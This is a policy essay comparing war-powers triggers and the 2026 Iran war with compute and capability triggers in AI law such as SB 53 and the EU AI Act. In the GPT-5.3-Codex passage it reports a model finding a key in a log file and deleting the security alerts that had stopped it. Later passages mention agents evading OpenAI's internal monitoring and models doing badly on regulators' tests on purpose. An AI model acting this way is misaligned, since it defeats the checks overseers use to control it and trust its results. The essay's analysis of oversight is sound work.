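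Government watchdogs announced on June 3 that they had begun a legally required review of the war. Gardenswartz and Bull (2026), in *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*, reported that the watchdogs acknowledged the conflict had lasted more than 60 days, while administration officials still maintained that hostilities had ended. That month the United States fired dozens of Tomahawk missiles at Iran, and Iran retaliated around the region. Al-Monitor (2026) reported Iran's warning in *Iran warns Mideast truce 'practically meaningless' after US strikes*.

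Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran on June 17, but by June 27 the United States and Iran were attacking each other again. They agreed to stop these "tit-for-tat strikes" two days later, as The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported.

On July 7, after Iranian attacks on commercial ships, the United States launched a new wave of strikes. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated July 10 that hostilities had resumed. His administration regarded the letter as opening a new 60-day window. Just Security had predicted in early May that the administration would argue this if the fighting resumed. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) notes that Trump called the July 7 strikes "defensive" and "limited" but kept American forces ready for further action. On July 13 he announced he was reimposing the blockade.

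A second truce in August, like the first, produced no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). PBS News' *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action* (2026) reported that in late September the Senate was preparing to vote again on ending the war. In early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the blockade was in force, peace talks had stalled, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. On December 4 an American F-16 went down over the strait. The military preliminarily found that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake, after Iran had launched drones and missiles toward ships and American forces.

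### Counting the days

The deadline depends on what the April ceasefire did to the count.

| Method | Where the count starts | When the 60 days end |
|---|---|---|
| One war since February | March 2, when the first report was due | May 1 |
| The ceasefire pauses the count | March 2, stopping on April 7 and resuming on July 7 | July 31 |
| The ceasefire ends the count, and the July strikes start another | July 9, when a report on those strikes was due | September 7 |
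| Every clash is a separate incident | Again with each clash | Never, unless one clash lasts 60 days |

December 4 is day 277 by the first method, which the war's opponents use, and day 148 by the third, which the administration uses. (Counting from the date on Trump's letter would move the September deadline by one day.) The Resolution also allows up to 30 more days to withdraw forces safely, but that would extend the latest of these deadlines only to October 7.

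Before the May letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing that the ceasefire had stopped the 60-day clock. If the clock had only been paused, the president would have had 24 days left in July. The administration instead treated the July strikes as a new conflict, which gave it back the 36 days it had already used.

Some arguments do support a fresh count. Ceasefires sometimes end wars, and if the two countries had kept the peace for five years, nobody would count a new war as part of the old one. The Resolution does not specify how long a pause must last to restart the count. A blockade in which nobody fired might also not have kept the old count going. Just Security argues that a blockade is an act of war, citing the Supreme Court and the Justice Department. But when the House committee explained the Resolution in 1973, it listed the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba among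 deployments with "no actual fighting but some risk", which require a report but have no deadline.

This blockade did involve firing, and the clashes between April and July are the main weakness in the administration's position. If they belonged to the war that began in February, the 60 days ended on May 1. If that war was over, each clash was a new use of force that needed its own report. A report on the May 4 fighting would have been due on May 6, and the 60 days would then have ended on July 5, before the July strikes began. To start counting in July, the administration has to treat every clash in between as a short, self-contained incident, which is the fourth method.

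If the administration treated the August truce as ending hostilities, as it did the April one, the next strike would begin a third 60-day period. A president could then fight indefinitely by announcing a ceasefire every couple of months.

News reports described the July notice as starting a new period in which Trump could use force without approval, and Ordoñez and Martínez (2026), in *Trump's Iran notice aims to reset war powers clock*, said on NPR that its purpose was to reset the count. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that even the first 60 days do not let the president use force freely, because the Resolution states that it gives him no authority to use force that he did not already have. The 60 days seem to serve mainly as time for Congress to decide whether to authorize the operation. A president who restarts the count gets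 more time to fight without a decision from Congress, which has already had its time to make one.

### How much to add together

A limit on days, operations or money works only if the law defines what counts toward the same total. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add together cash deposits that they know one customer made on the same day. A separate provision makes it a crime to split up deposits to avoid the report. The War Powers Resolution has no equivalent of either rule.

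Counting too many hostilities as one conflict also causes problems. Just Security notes that the Trump administration has also argued that the United States has been in hostilities with Iran since 1979. If the 60 days had started then, they would have expired decades before the 2026 war, leaving Congress no time to consider a new operation.

Congress could choose something in between, such as treating all fighting against the same enemy as one operation unless 60 days pass without an attack by either side. April 7 and July 7 are 91 days apart, so the administration would still have claimed that the limit had restarted if it could ignore the clashes between those dates. If those clashes counted, no quiet period lasted 60 days and the original deadline would stand. The rule would therefore need to define an attack, and "exchange of fire" would be a poor definition because a destroyer can disable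 a ship that does not shoot back.

### One training effort in several pieces

AI developers could divide their work in similar ways. No developer is publicly known to have done so to avoid a legal trigger, so the examples below are hypothetical. The texts leave some of them open and rule out others.

The closest equivalent of a ceasefire would be to stop training a model just below a threshold and resume later under a new version number. This should not avoid the threshold in Europe or California, since both count later training of the same model toward its total computation. A developer that paused at 9 × 10^25 operations and then used another 2 × 10^25 would have a model above California's threshold of 10^26, however long it waited.

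Splitting the work among separate models is more promising for a developer. Suppose it trained ten specialized models with 2 × 10^25 operations each, and wrote software to send every question to the most suitable one. Customers would use a single product built with 2 × 10^26 operations in total, but none of its models would reach California's threshold. Foreign buyers avoided the old supercomputer limits in a similar way, by linking ordinary machines. This split would fail in Europe, where each model would exceed the 10^25 threshold, but a developer could try it with smaller models.

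A developer could also divide the work among companies. California counts affiliates' revenue when it decides who is a large developer, so a rich company can't avoid that status by putting its models in a subsidiary with no sales. But it has no similar rule for computation. If one company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company then added another 6 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model. Yet neither company would have used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on the wording alone neither would seem to have a frontier developer's duties. A court might well reject such an obvious arrangement, particularly if the same executives had planned both stages.

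Europe's one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model has a comparable weakness. Three companies in turn could each add 30 percent to the training compute of the model they received, staying under a third each time. Together they would turn a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP into one trained with about 1.76 × 10^25. The Commission could still hold one of the companies responsible, but it would first have to discover the chain of modifications.

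A continuously updated model is a closer parallel to the Iran war, because the updates follow one another in time and no single date marks a new release. California requires a new public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Suppose that each monthly update improves a model by 3 percent on some measure. No update looks substantial compared with the previous month's version, but after a year the model is 43 percent better than the version in the last public report (1.03^12 ≈ 1.43). The law does not specify which comparison to use, so a developer could compare each update only with the previous month's version.

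Europe's code of practice, with its updates for material changes, is closer to the second comparison. But the developer decides which changes are material, much as a president decides when one incident has ended and another has begun.

Adding up computation is easier than deciding whether a war has paused, because operations leave records and a break in training does not reduce the total. Lawmakers face a harder choice about how far back to count. If a new model's total included the computation behind every earlier model that helped produce its training data, almost every model a large developer made would eventually exceed the threshold, including small models that pose little danger. Europe avoids that result by excluding the computation behind the teacher model in distillation, but this lets a developer start a new count with each generation.

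## Who decides whether a trigger has been met, and who can overrule them?

Whoever a law regulates is usually the first to decide whether a trigger has been met. A president decides whether American forces are in hostilities, and an AI company decides whether a new model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The president's decision nearly always stands, because Congress in practice needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to force a withdrawal, and courts have refused to hear lawmakers' lawsuits. An AI company's decision is easier to overturn, since regulators can sue or fine the company. But regulators know much less than the company about what its models can do, and in California the company also writes the safety rules it has to follow.

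### How Congress lost its simple majority

Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to remove forces from unauthorized hostilities if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. Under the 1973 design, a simple majority in each chamber could therefore overrule a president who denied that the 60-day limit applied.

The Supreme Court undermined that design in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case. Immigration law had let a single chamber of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision to allow a foreigner to stay. The court ruled that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that nobody has tested section 5(c) in court, but most lawyers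 expect it to fail for the same reason. Some scholars think the ruling does not apply to section 5(c). The advocacy group Demand Progress argues that Congress wrote the section specifically to bind the president, so its constitutionality is still an open question.

If most lawyers are right, Congress can force a withdrawal only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every senator votes, that means 67 votes instead of 51, so a president can continue a war with the support of only 34 senators. The 60-day limit is legally more secure because it requires no further vote. But it does little to restrain a president who says there are no hostilities, which is when Congress most needs a way to overrule him.

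Later in 1983, Congress partly repaired the damage by giving joint resolutions on withdrawal a fast track in the Senate, where opponents can otherwise block a measure unless 60 senators vote to proceed. The House got no equivalent, so members there who oppose a war usually have to rely on concurrent resolutions, which have a separate fast track under the 1973 law. As a result, the two chambers often vote on different measures, and Congress may never pass either one even if majorities in both chambers favor withdrawal.

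### Why courts have not settled the question

During the Kosovo war, 31 members of the House asked a court to declare that President Clinton was breaking the War Powers Resolution. The House had sent a confusing message about the war. On one day in April 1999, it rejected a declaration of war 427 to 2, tied 213 to 213 on authorizing the air strikes, and voted 290 to 139 against ordering a withdrawal. Congress also voted to fund the campaign.

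In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the D.C. Circuit appeals court dismissed the case. It held that the members of Congress who sued lacked standing, the right to bring a particular claim, because they still had "ample legislative power" to stop the war. Congress could forbid the war by law, refuse to pay for it, or impeach the president.

The court sent the members back to those remedies, but the majority opinion does not discuss how hard they are to use. A president can veto a law that forbids a war or takes back money Congress has already approved, and just over a third of one chamber is enough to sustain the veto. Removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate. Congress can refuse new money by a simple majority, but a president may be able to fight for months on what he already has.

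Two of the judges disagreed about whether anyone else could have sued. Judge Silberman thought not, because the word "hostilities" was too imprecise for a court to apply. The plaintiffs had cited a House report that defined it to include situations where troops could reasonably expect hostile fire. Silberman replied that any competent commander would expect hostile fire whenever American soldiers faced the armed forces of a country that was not an ally. He added that it didn't matter how obvious the fighting was in a particular case. Judge Tatel thought courts could decide whether the air campaign exceeded the president's authority if someone with standing sued. The plaintiffs had warned that the standing requirement might leave only members of the military able to sue, by challenging their own orders.

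Ten House members tried again over Libya in 2011, in *Kucinich v. Obama*, and Judge Reggie Walton dismissed that case too. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *War Powers Suit Dismissed*, he wrote that earlier decisions had "all but foreclosed" such suits by members of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Litigation Initiated by Members of Congress* covers eight suits that reached a final ruling. In all eight, the courts left the dispute to Congress and the president, but they didn't rule out that they might one day have to decide such a dispute.

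American courts were once more willing to rule on disputes over war powers. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, describes an 1804 case in which the Supreme Court held that a navy captain had broken the law by seizing a ship, even though he was following the president's orders, because Congress had authorized only other kinds of seizures. Ruhl writes that the courts began to avoid such disputes after 1945.

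### The votes on Iran

By early June 2026, seven joint resolutions against the Iran war had failed in the Senate and two concurrent resolutions had failed in the House. Several legislators then changed their positions. The war had become unpopular and had passed the 60-day deadline, and some Republicans had lost primaries to challengers backed by President Trump.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Vote | Result |
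|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Senate | 50–47 | Moved a joint resolution out of committee |
| June 3 | House | 215–208 | Passed a concurrent resolution ordering withdrawal |
| June 23 | Senate | 50–48 | Passed the same concurrent resolution |
| July 23 | House | 214–208 | Passed a second resolution |
| July 23 | Senate | 47–49 | Rejected a similar resolution |
| September 24 | Senate | 49–50 | Rejected a resolution that the House had passed |
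| November 19 | Senate | 48–51 | Rejected another resolution that the House had passed |

The June 23 vote was the first time such a measure had passed both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that two absent Republicans would have voted against it. Their votes would have produced a tie, and a tied measure fails unless the vice president supports it. Overriding a veto would have required 66 of the 98 senators who voted, and 282 of the 423 House members who voted on June 3.

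Before the vote, Senator James Risch, an Idaho Republican, told his colleagues that the resolution would have no effect. "The President isn't going to pay any attention to it," he said (Congressional Record, 2026). He argued that the Supreme Court had ruled the procedure unconstitutional and that no American forces were in hostilities with Iran at that moment. Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless", according to Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*. Two weeks after the vote, he ordered a new wave of strikes.

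The resolution also exempted forces needed to defend the United States or an ally against imminent attack, and Trump described the July strikes as "defensive". Even if the resolution had been binding, he would have been the first to decide whether the exemption applied.

In November, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia reminded the Senate that the president had not complied with the June resolution. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) reports that three Republicans supported the new measure and one Democrat opposed it.

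Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, reports that NIAC Action, an advocacy group for Iranian Americans, sued over the war on the day of the September vote. The group is not a member of Congress, so the reasoning in *Campbell* does not directly rule out its case. But it has to show that the war injured the people it represents in a way a court can remedy. It based its claim on the Constitution's clause about declaring war, which Silberman also considered unsuitable for judges to apply.

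### What the Resolution still achieves

In 2026, the War Powers Resolution's fast-track procedures let a minority party force votes that the leaders of both chambers would have preferred to avoid. The June 23 vote was the tenth that Senate Democrats had forced on the war. Members had to take a public position a few months before an election, when only one in four Americans told pollsters that the war had been worth its costs. Ruhl's conclusion that the law works mainly as "a minimal reporting framework" understates these effects.

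Republicans who voted against the war also faced pressure. Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reports that Trump called the four who did in the first House vote "GRANDSTANDERS!" and said they should be ashamed. Senate support for withdrawal did not grow as the war continued, with 50 votes in June and 48 in November.

Anderson makes a more legal argument for the votes. When presidents use force without authorization, their lawyers rely partly on past cases in which presidents did so and Congress accepted it. Even without legal force, a resolution of disapproval is strong evidence that Congress no longer accepts it. The executive branch has itself cited nonbinding resolutions as evidence when they supported a president, so it can hardly dismiss a resolution of disapproval for being nonbinding.

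Some judges have also suggested that they would hear a war powers case if Congress and the president were at an "impasse". In a 1979 case about ending a treaty, Justice Lewis Powell thought the dispute was not ready for a court, partly because the Senate had not passed even a simple resolution objecting. The June vote met that condition more fully than any earlier vote on a war. But Anderson wrote before that vote, and a government lawyer could easily argue from the Senate's later rejections that Congress has since changed its mind.

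Failed votes can lead to binding limits later. Anderson notes that the coalition against American support for the war in Yemen could not override Trump's veto in 2019, but got restrictions into later defense bills that he needed to sign. This took longer than 60 days and depended on bills the president wanted for other reasons.

### Safety plans that companies write themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's own promises enforceable. Large developers must have a plan, usually called a safety framework, for preventing catastrophic risks. These are incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law also forbids misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework.

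SB 53 has two layers of triggers. The legislature defined the first, which consists of thresholds for compute and revenue. The company defines the second in its framework, with triggers such as a level of hacking ability at which it must add safeguards. The company chooses the level, designs the tests and judges the results. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

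Legislators had some reason to let companies define the trigger in their own frameworks. Nobody in the state government could have written good tests for AI hacking ability in 2025, and any numbers in the statute would soon have been out of date. A company can update its framework as its models change, so this kind of trigger is less likely to become outdated. But the company that the trigger restrains also controls what it means. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

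### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. The company's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by the harm they could enable. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

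OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's warning levels on all three of its cybersecurity tests. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the High capability level, so it treated the model as High and added safeguards against misuse by hackers.

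The Midas Project complained that this was not enough. According to Nolan, the framework also requires safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas read the framework as requiring these for any model with High cybersecurity risk, and argued that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

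The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, and acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Midas pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. The system card describes the results of the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one early attempt, the model set off alerts that stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the attack. But the model solved none of the longer, multi-stage attacks it was given by Irregular, an outside security company.

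Even when a framework's threshold is clear, its results can vary greatly depending on what the company does when it is unsure whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to the two conditions. It added safeguards for hacking ability because it could not show that the model was below the threshold, but left them out for autonomy because its tests had not shown that the model was above it. OpenAI admitted that it could not measure autonomy reliably, so if it had treated autonomy as cautiously as hacking, its own reading of the framework might also have required the extra safeguards.

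California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. The office makes the final decision on whether to bring a case, so its silence left OpenAI's interpretation in effect.

A similar argument arose in July over whether a model that OpenAI was using internally had reached "Critical," the framework's highest level. The company must have suitable safeguards in place before it continues developing a model at that level. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston agreed. They could compare published accounts of the model's behavior with the framework's wording, but they could not test the model.

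### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

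Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

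METR and Anthropic both thought that AI was speeding up the work. METR estimated the rate of progress that had already occurred. Anthropic relied on the part of its threshold that concerns the future, so it could accept the trigger without saying that its current models had met it. These positions are compatible, because METR was not ruling on Anthropic's policy. The difference could still matter if current models had already met the threshold, since someone could then ask when they did so and whether the August report should have disclosed it.

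The order of events suggests but does not prove that METR's work influenced Anthropic. When Anthropic accepted a trigger in its own policy, outsiders had already seen some of the evidence. The filing gave the company another reason to be careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a stock offering. Outsiders were less able to correct OpenAI in February, because that dispute depended on a test result that only the company could fully check.

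### Who can check a company's answer?

In California, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of the law's $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. The European Commission has stronger powers over the most capable models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

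Neither regulator has staff working inside the companies, but private evaluators now do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners American regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

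OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's earlier work at OpenAI shows why this access is valuable. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap that an outsider who could only read the company's framework would not have found. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

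Redactions limit how far the public can rely on these reports. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative about the speed-up, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the support for it. They are still better off than readers of the Justice Department's position on the boat strikes, because METR is independent of the company and has seen the evidence.

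METR has less authority than the bank examiners it is compared to. A bank examiner works for a government agency, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and can recommend penalties. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and cannot order Anthropic to do anything. A company that dislikes an evaluator's reports could presumably decline to renew the agreement, though it would have to explain why.

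Employees are the other likely source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a danger to the attorney general, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, so an embedded evaluator would probably not be covered. The main provisions may also not cover an engineer who notices a problem but whose job does not involve safety. Employees can also only report what they recognize as a problem, and in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the staff who ran the tests might have sincerely agreed with the company's interpretation.

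### Where the comparison with presidents breaks down

Presidents who send forces abroad claim authority directly from the Constitution. Their lawyers argue that a president can use force on his own if it serves important national interests and falls short of a full war, and that Congress may be unable to limit some of that power. A president can act on this view unless two-thirds of Congress objects. An AI company has no comparable claim. It can argue that a regulation violates its rights, for example by forcing it to publish statements, but it has to win that argument in court before it can act on it.

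Courts also treat companies differently. The members of Congress who sued in *Campbell* lost because they lacked standing, but a statute that names the attorney general as its enforcer avoids that problem. Judges have declined to define "hostilities", but they routinely interpret vague terms in business law, such as "restraint of trade". Vague wording would still help a company, because courts are reluctant to punish someone for breaking a rule that did not give fair warning of what it required. OpenAI's claim that its framework was ambiguous would therefore probably be part of its defense. OpenAI wrote the framework itself, which ought to weaken that defense, but SB 53 does not require courts to read unclear passages against their author.

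Disputes over AI triggers also differ from disputes over war powers in what people disagree about. In Kosovo, Libya and Iran, everybody knew that American forces were dropping bombs, and people argued mostly about what to call it. More information would not have changed the result much. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, people disagreed about both the framework's wording and what the model could do, which even OpenAI could not measure with confidence. Inspectors and evaluators are therefore likely to achieve more with AI than they could with war powers, but they cannot resolve every case, because some facts cannot be established until somebody invents a better test.

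Two lessons from war powers also apply to companies. Whoever first decides whether a trigger has been met has the advantage if everyone else must gather a majority or sue to change that decision. Checks that depend on the regulated party's cooperation are also weak. Congress can end a president's war by a simple majority only if he signs the measure, and evaluators need the company's permission to enter its building and sometimes to publish what they found.

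An interpretation can also become accepted because no one challenges it. Presidents cite decades of strikes that Congress never authorized as evidence that Congress accepts them. A regulator's inaction does not change a statute in the same way, but other developers will notice which interpretations go unpunished. If California never says whether OpenAI fairly interpreted "in conjunction with" in its framework, other companies may write similar conditions into their own frameworks or interpret existing ones just as narrowly.

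### When the government uses the AI

Many of the differences disappear when the government itself uses AI. SB 53 regulates developers, and a state generally cannot regulate how federal agencies operate. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. California could still sue a company for breaking its own framework while building a model for the Pentagon, but it could not sue the Pentagon for using that model to choose targets.

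The Defense Department's own officials interpret and apply its directive on autonomous weapons, including the undefined word "appropriate". They can also classify the evidence. A member of Congress who sued over their decision would probably face the same objection as the members who sued in *Campbell*.

Military use can also make oversight harder by dividing information between the developer and the officers who use the model. The developer may understand the model but not know how officers are using it, while the officers know what they asked for but not why the model answered as it did. A congressional committee would need both kinds of information to judge whether a person really made the decision.

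A new federal AI regulator might not help much here. The three main bills in Congress would put it in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. The regulator could overrule a company that misread a trigger, but it could overrule the military only by persuading the president to side with Commerce against the military, possibly over a war he had ordered.

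## How can a trigger be written so that it lasts?

However it is worded, a trigger won't last unless someone can enforce it against the people it restrains, so better drafting would probably do more for AI law than for the law on war powers. Where a regulator or a court can act, the most useful drafting choices seem to be letting any one of several conditions start the duty and giving officials express power to change those conditions. Definitions, purpose clauses and rules against avoidance also help, but each mostly addresses one kind of failure.

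### Defining the disputed word

Defining a trigger's key terms in the statute helps guard against later reinterpretation. Just Security argues that Congress would have been "on much stronger footing" if it had put the House committee's broad explanation of "hostilities" into a definitions section of the War Powers Resolution in 1973.

The *National Security Powers Act of 2021* (U.S. Senate, 2021) defines hostilities as "any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against United States forces", even if the force is remote or intermittent. That last provision was evidently written to answer the executive branch's arguments. Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders, who rarely agree, introduced the bill in July 2021 to repeal and replace the War Powers Resolution, but it never became law. Under its definition, the Libya campaign, the 2025 boat strikes and the scattered clashes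 of the Tanker War are all hostilities.

Some old disputes would continue under the new definition. Refueling Saudi bombers would count only if it made the United States a party to the conflict, or was more likely than not to do so. A cyberattack that destroys centrifuges is arguably not "potentially lethal". A blockade in which nobody fires would need authorization only if fighting was more likely than not, and the president would be the first to estimate that likelihood. In other cases the definition is very broad, since one rifle shot at a marine guarding an embassy would meet it.

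Precise definitions protect a trigger from reinterpretation, but they also become outdated, which can make drift worse. The 1992 law on home recording defined its terms in great detail, and the Rio was not covered because of the law's definition of a "digital musical recording."

### Stating the purpose

Lawmakers can use a purpose clause to tell judges and officials what the proxy stands for. *The governance misspecification problem* recommends such clauses for compute thresholds and suggests adding an instruction to interpret every provision in light of the purpose. It argues that even a judge who normally sticks to the literal text would have to follow that instruction. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work.

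When Congress passed the federal racketeering law in 1970, it directed courts to construe the law liberally to carry out its remedial purposes. The Supreme Court cited that instruction in 1985 when it refused to narrow the law, but held in 1993 that the instruction did not let courts apply the law to purposes Congress never had. A similar instruction can therefore help a regulator when a word in a trigger is unclear, but probably not when the text leaves an activity out.

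A purpose clause is effective only if a judge will use it to interpret the law. The War Powers Resolution has always had one, but its reference to the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president has not prevented narrow readings of "hostilities". The U.S. Congress' *War Powers Amendments of 2021* (2021), another reform bill, would restate the history in its findings, including that Congress acted in response to "unconstitutional executive branch actions". Those findings seem unlikely to change a president's mind.

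### Describing effects instead of technology

The usual answer to drift is technology-neutral drafting, which describes what a thing does rather than how it works. The Senate's definition of hostilities is technology-neutral because it refers to lethal force rather than to troops or aircraft.

Technology-neutral wording can cover more than lawmakers intended. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned any "technology, product, service, device, component" designed mainly to break copy protection. One of its sponsors said the provision was aimed at "black boxes", physical gadgets for piracy. Pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the ban to the programs and even to web links leading to them, which raised free speech problems. *The governance misspecification problem* counts this as a failure, because Congress banned more than it intended. But the broad wording also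 served its purpose, since a law limited to black boxes would have missed nearly all the piracy.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a worse case. It makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access. Read literally, that covers people who share a password with a partner or check social media at work against company policy. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules before courts narrowed the law. One appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". When a law is this vague, careful people avoid lawful work that it might cover, while careless people take the risk.

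Technology-neutral wording can also leave things out. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, because the law was not supposed to single out a technique. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and its underlying model had no particular use. Legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, including the compute threshold, to keep the Act from being badly out of date. They did so over objections from France, Germany and Italy that this was no longer neutral.

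### Several conditions, any one of which is enough

The choice between "and" and "or" may be the most important wording in a trigger. If a law applies only when a product meets every condition, a company can stay outside it by avoiding just one, as Nvidia did when it cut the link speed of its chips, but if any one condition is enough, the company has to avoid them all.

To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose a law uses three independent tests, each of which misses 40 percent of dangerous models and catches 5 percent of harmless ones.

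| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 40% | 5% |
| A model must meet all three | 78.4% | about 0.01% |
| Any one is enough | 6.4% | 14.3% |

Real tests overlap, which would make the gain smaller but not eliminate it. Alternative conditions increase coverage, but they also catch more harmless work.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a simple form of this design. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the kind most likely to help design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there is little record of how well it worked.

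In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest one threshold for general ability and others for particular kinds of danger. To limit the burden, they would consider letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions. That would address the 14 percent in the table fairly well, provided the regulator has enough staff.

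Alternative conditions also need to have the same consequence. Only one of the three reporting conditions in the War Powers Resolution starts the 60-day limit, so presidents avoid citing that one.

### Testing what a model can do

A trigger based on tested capability comes closest to the underlying concern, which is what a model can do. It would cover a distilled model, a small model with clever training, and any other model that reaches a dangerous level of capability by a route the drafters did not foresee.

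According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, covered any model expected to have "similar or greater performance" than one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. As algorithms improved, the clause would have covered models trained with less compute, without an amendment. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms improve performance as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. At that rate, a model trained two years later would need only about 1.6 × 10^25 operations to match the 2024 model's performance.

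But as far as anyone outside the companies knew, nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that did not exist. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

Writing actual test scores into the trigger would avoid that problem, but tests can be gamed. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. An AI developer could train a model to do badly on the regulator's questions, or make little effort to get its best performance. The model might also recognize the test without being trained to. Regulators can respond by keeping the questions secret and choosing how much inference compute and which tools the model gets. Brundage and colleagues make the more general recommendation that auditors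 set their own measures.

A capability test can't be run until the model is trained, and general benchmarks miss specialized systems. A model trained on genetic data, for example, might be dangerous in one field and perform poorly at everything else.

### Regulating the company

A law could base its trigger on the company building the models instead of on each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the case for this "entity-based" approach in 2025, with a company's spending on AI research as the likely trigger. Brundage and colleagues, in an auditing proposal to which both men contributed, argue that assessing models one at a time is misleading because risk comes from how a company's models, hardware and management interact, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

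A spending trigger is hard to avoid by technical means. A company's total is the same however it divides the money among pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and inference, whether or not it releases the result, and even if it splits one product into ten models. A regulator can also use a spending trigger to identify which companies to watch before anyone has built anything, which it can't do with a release test or a capability test.

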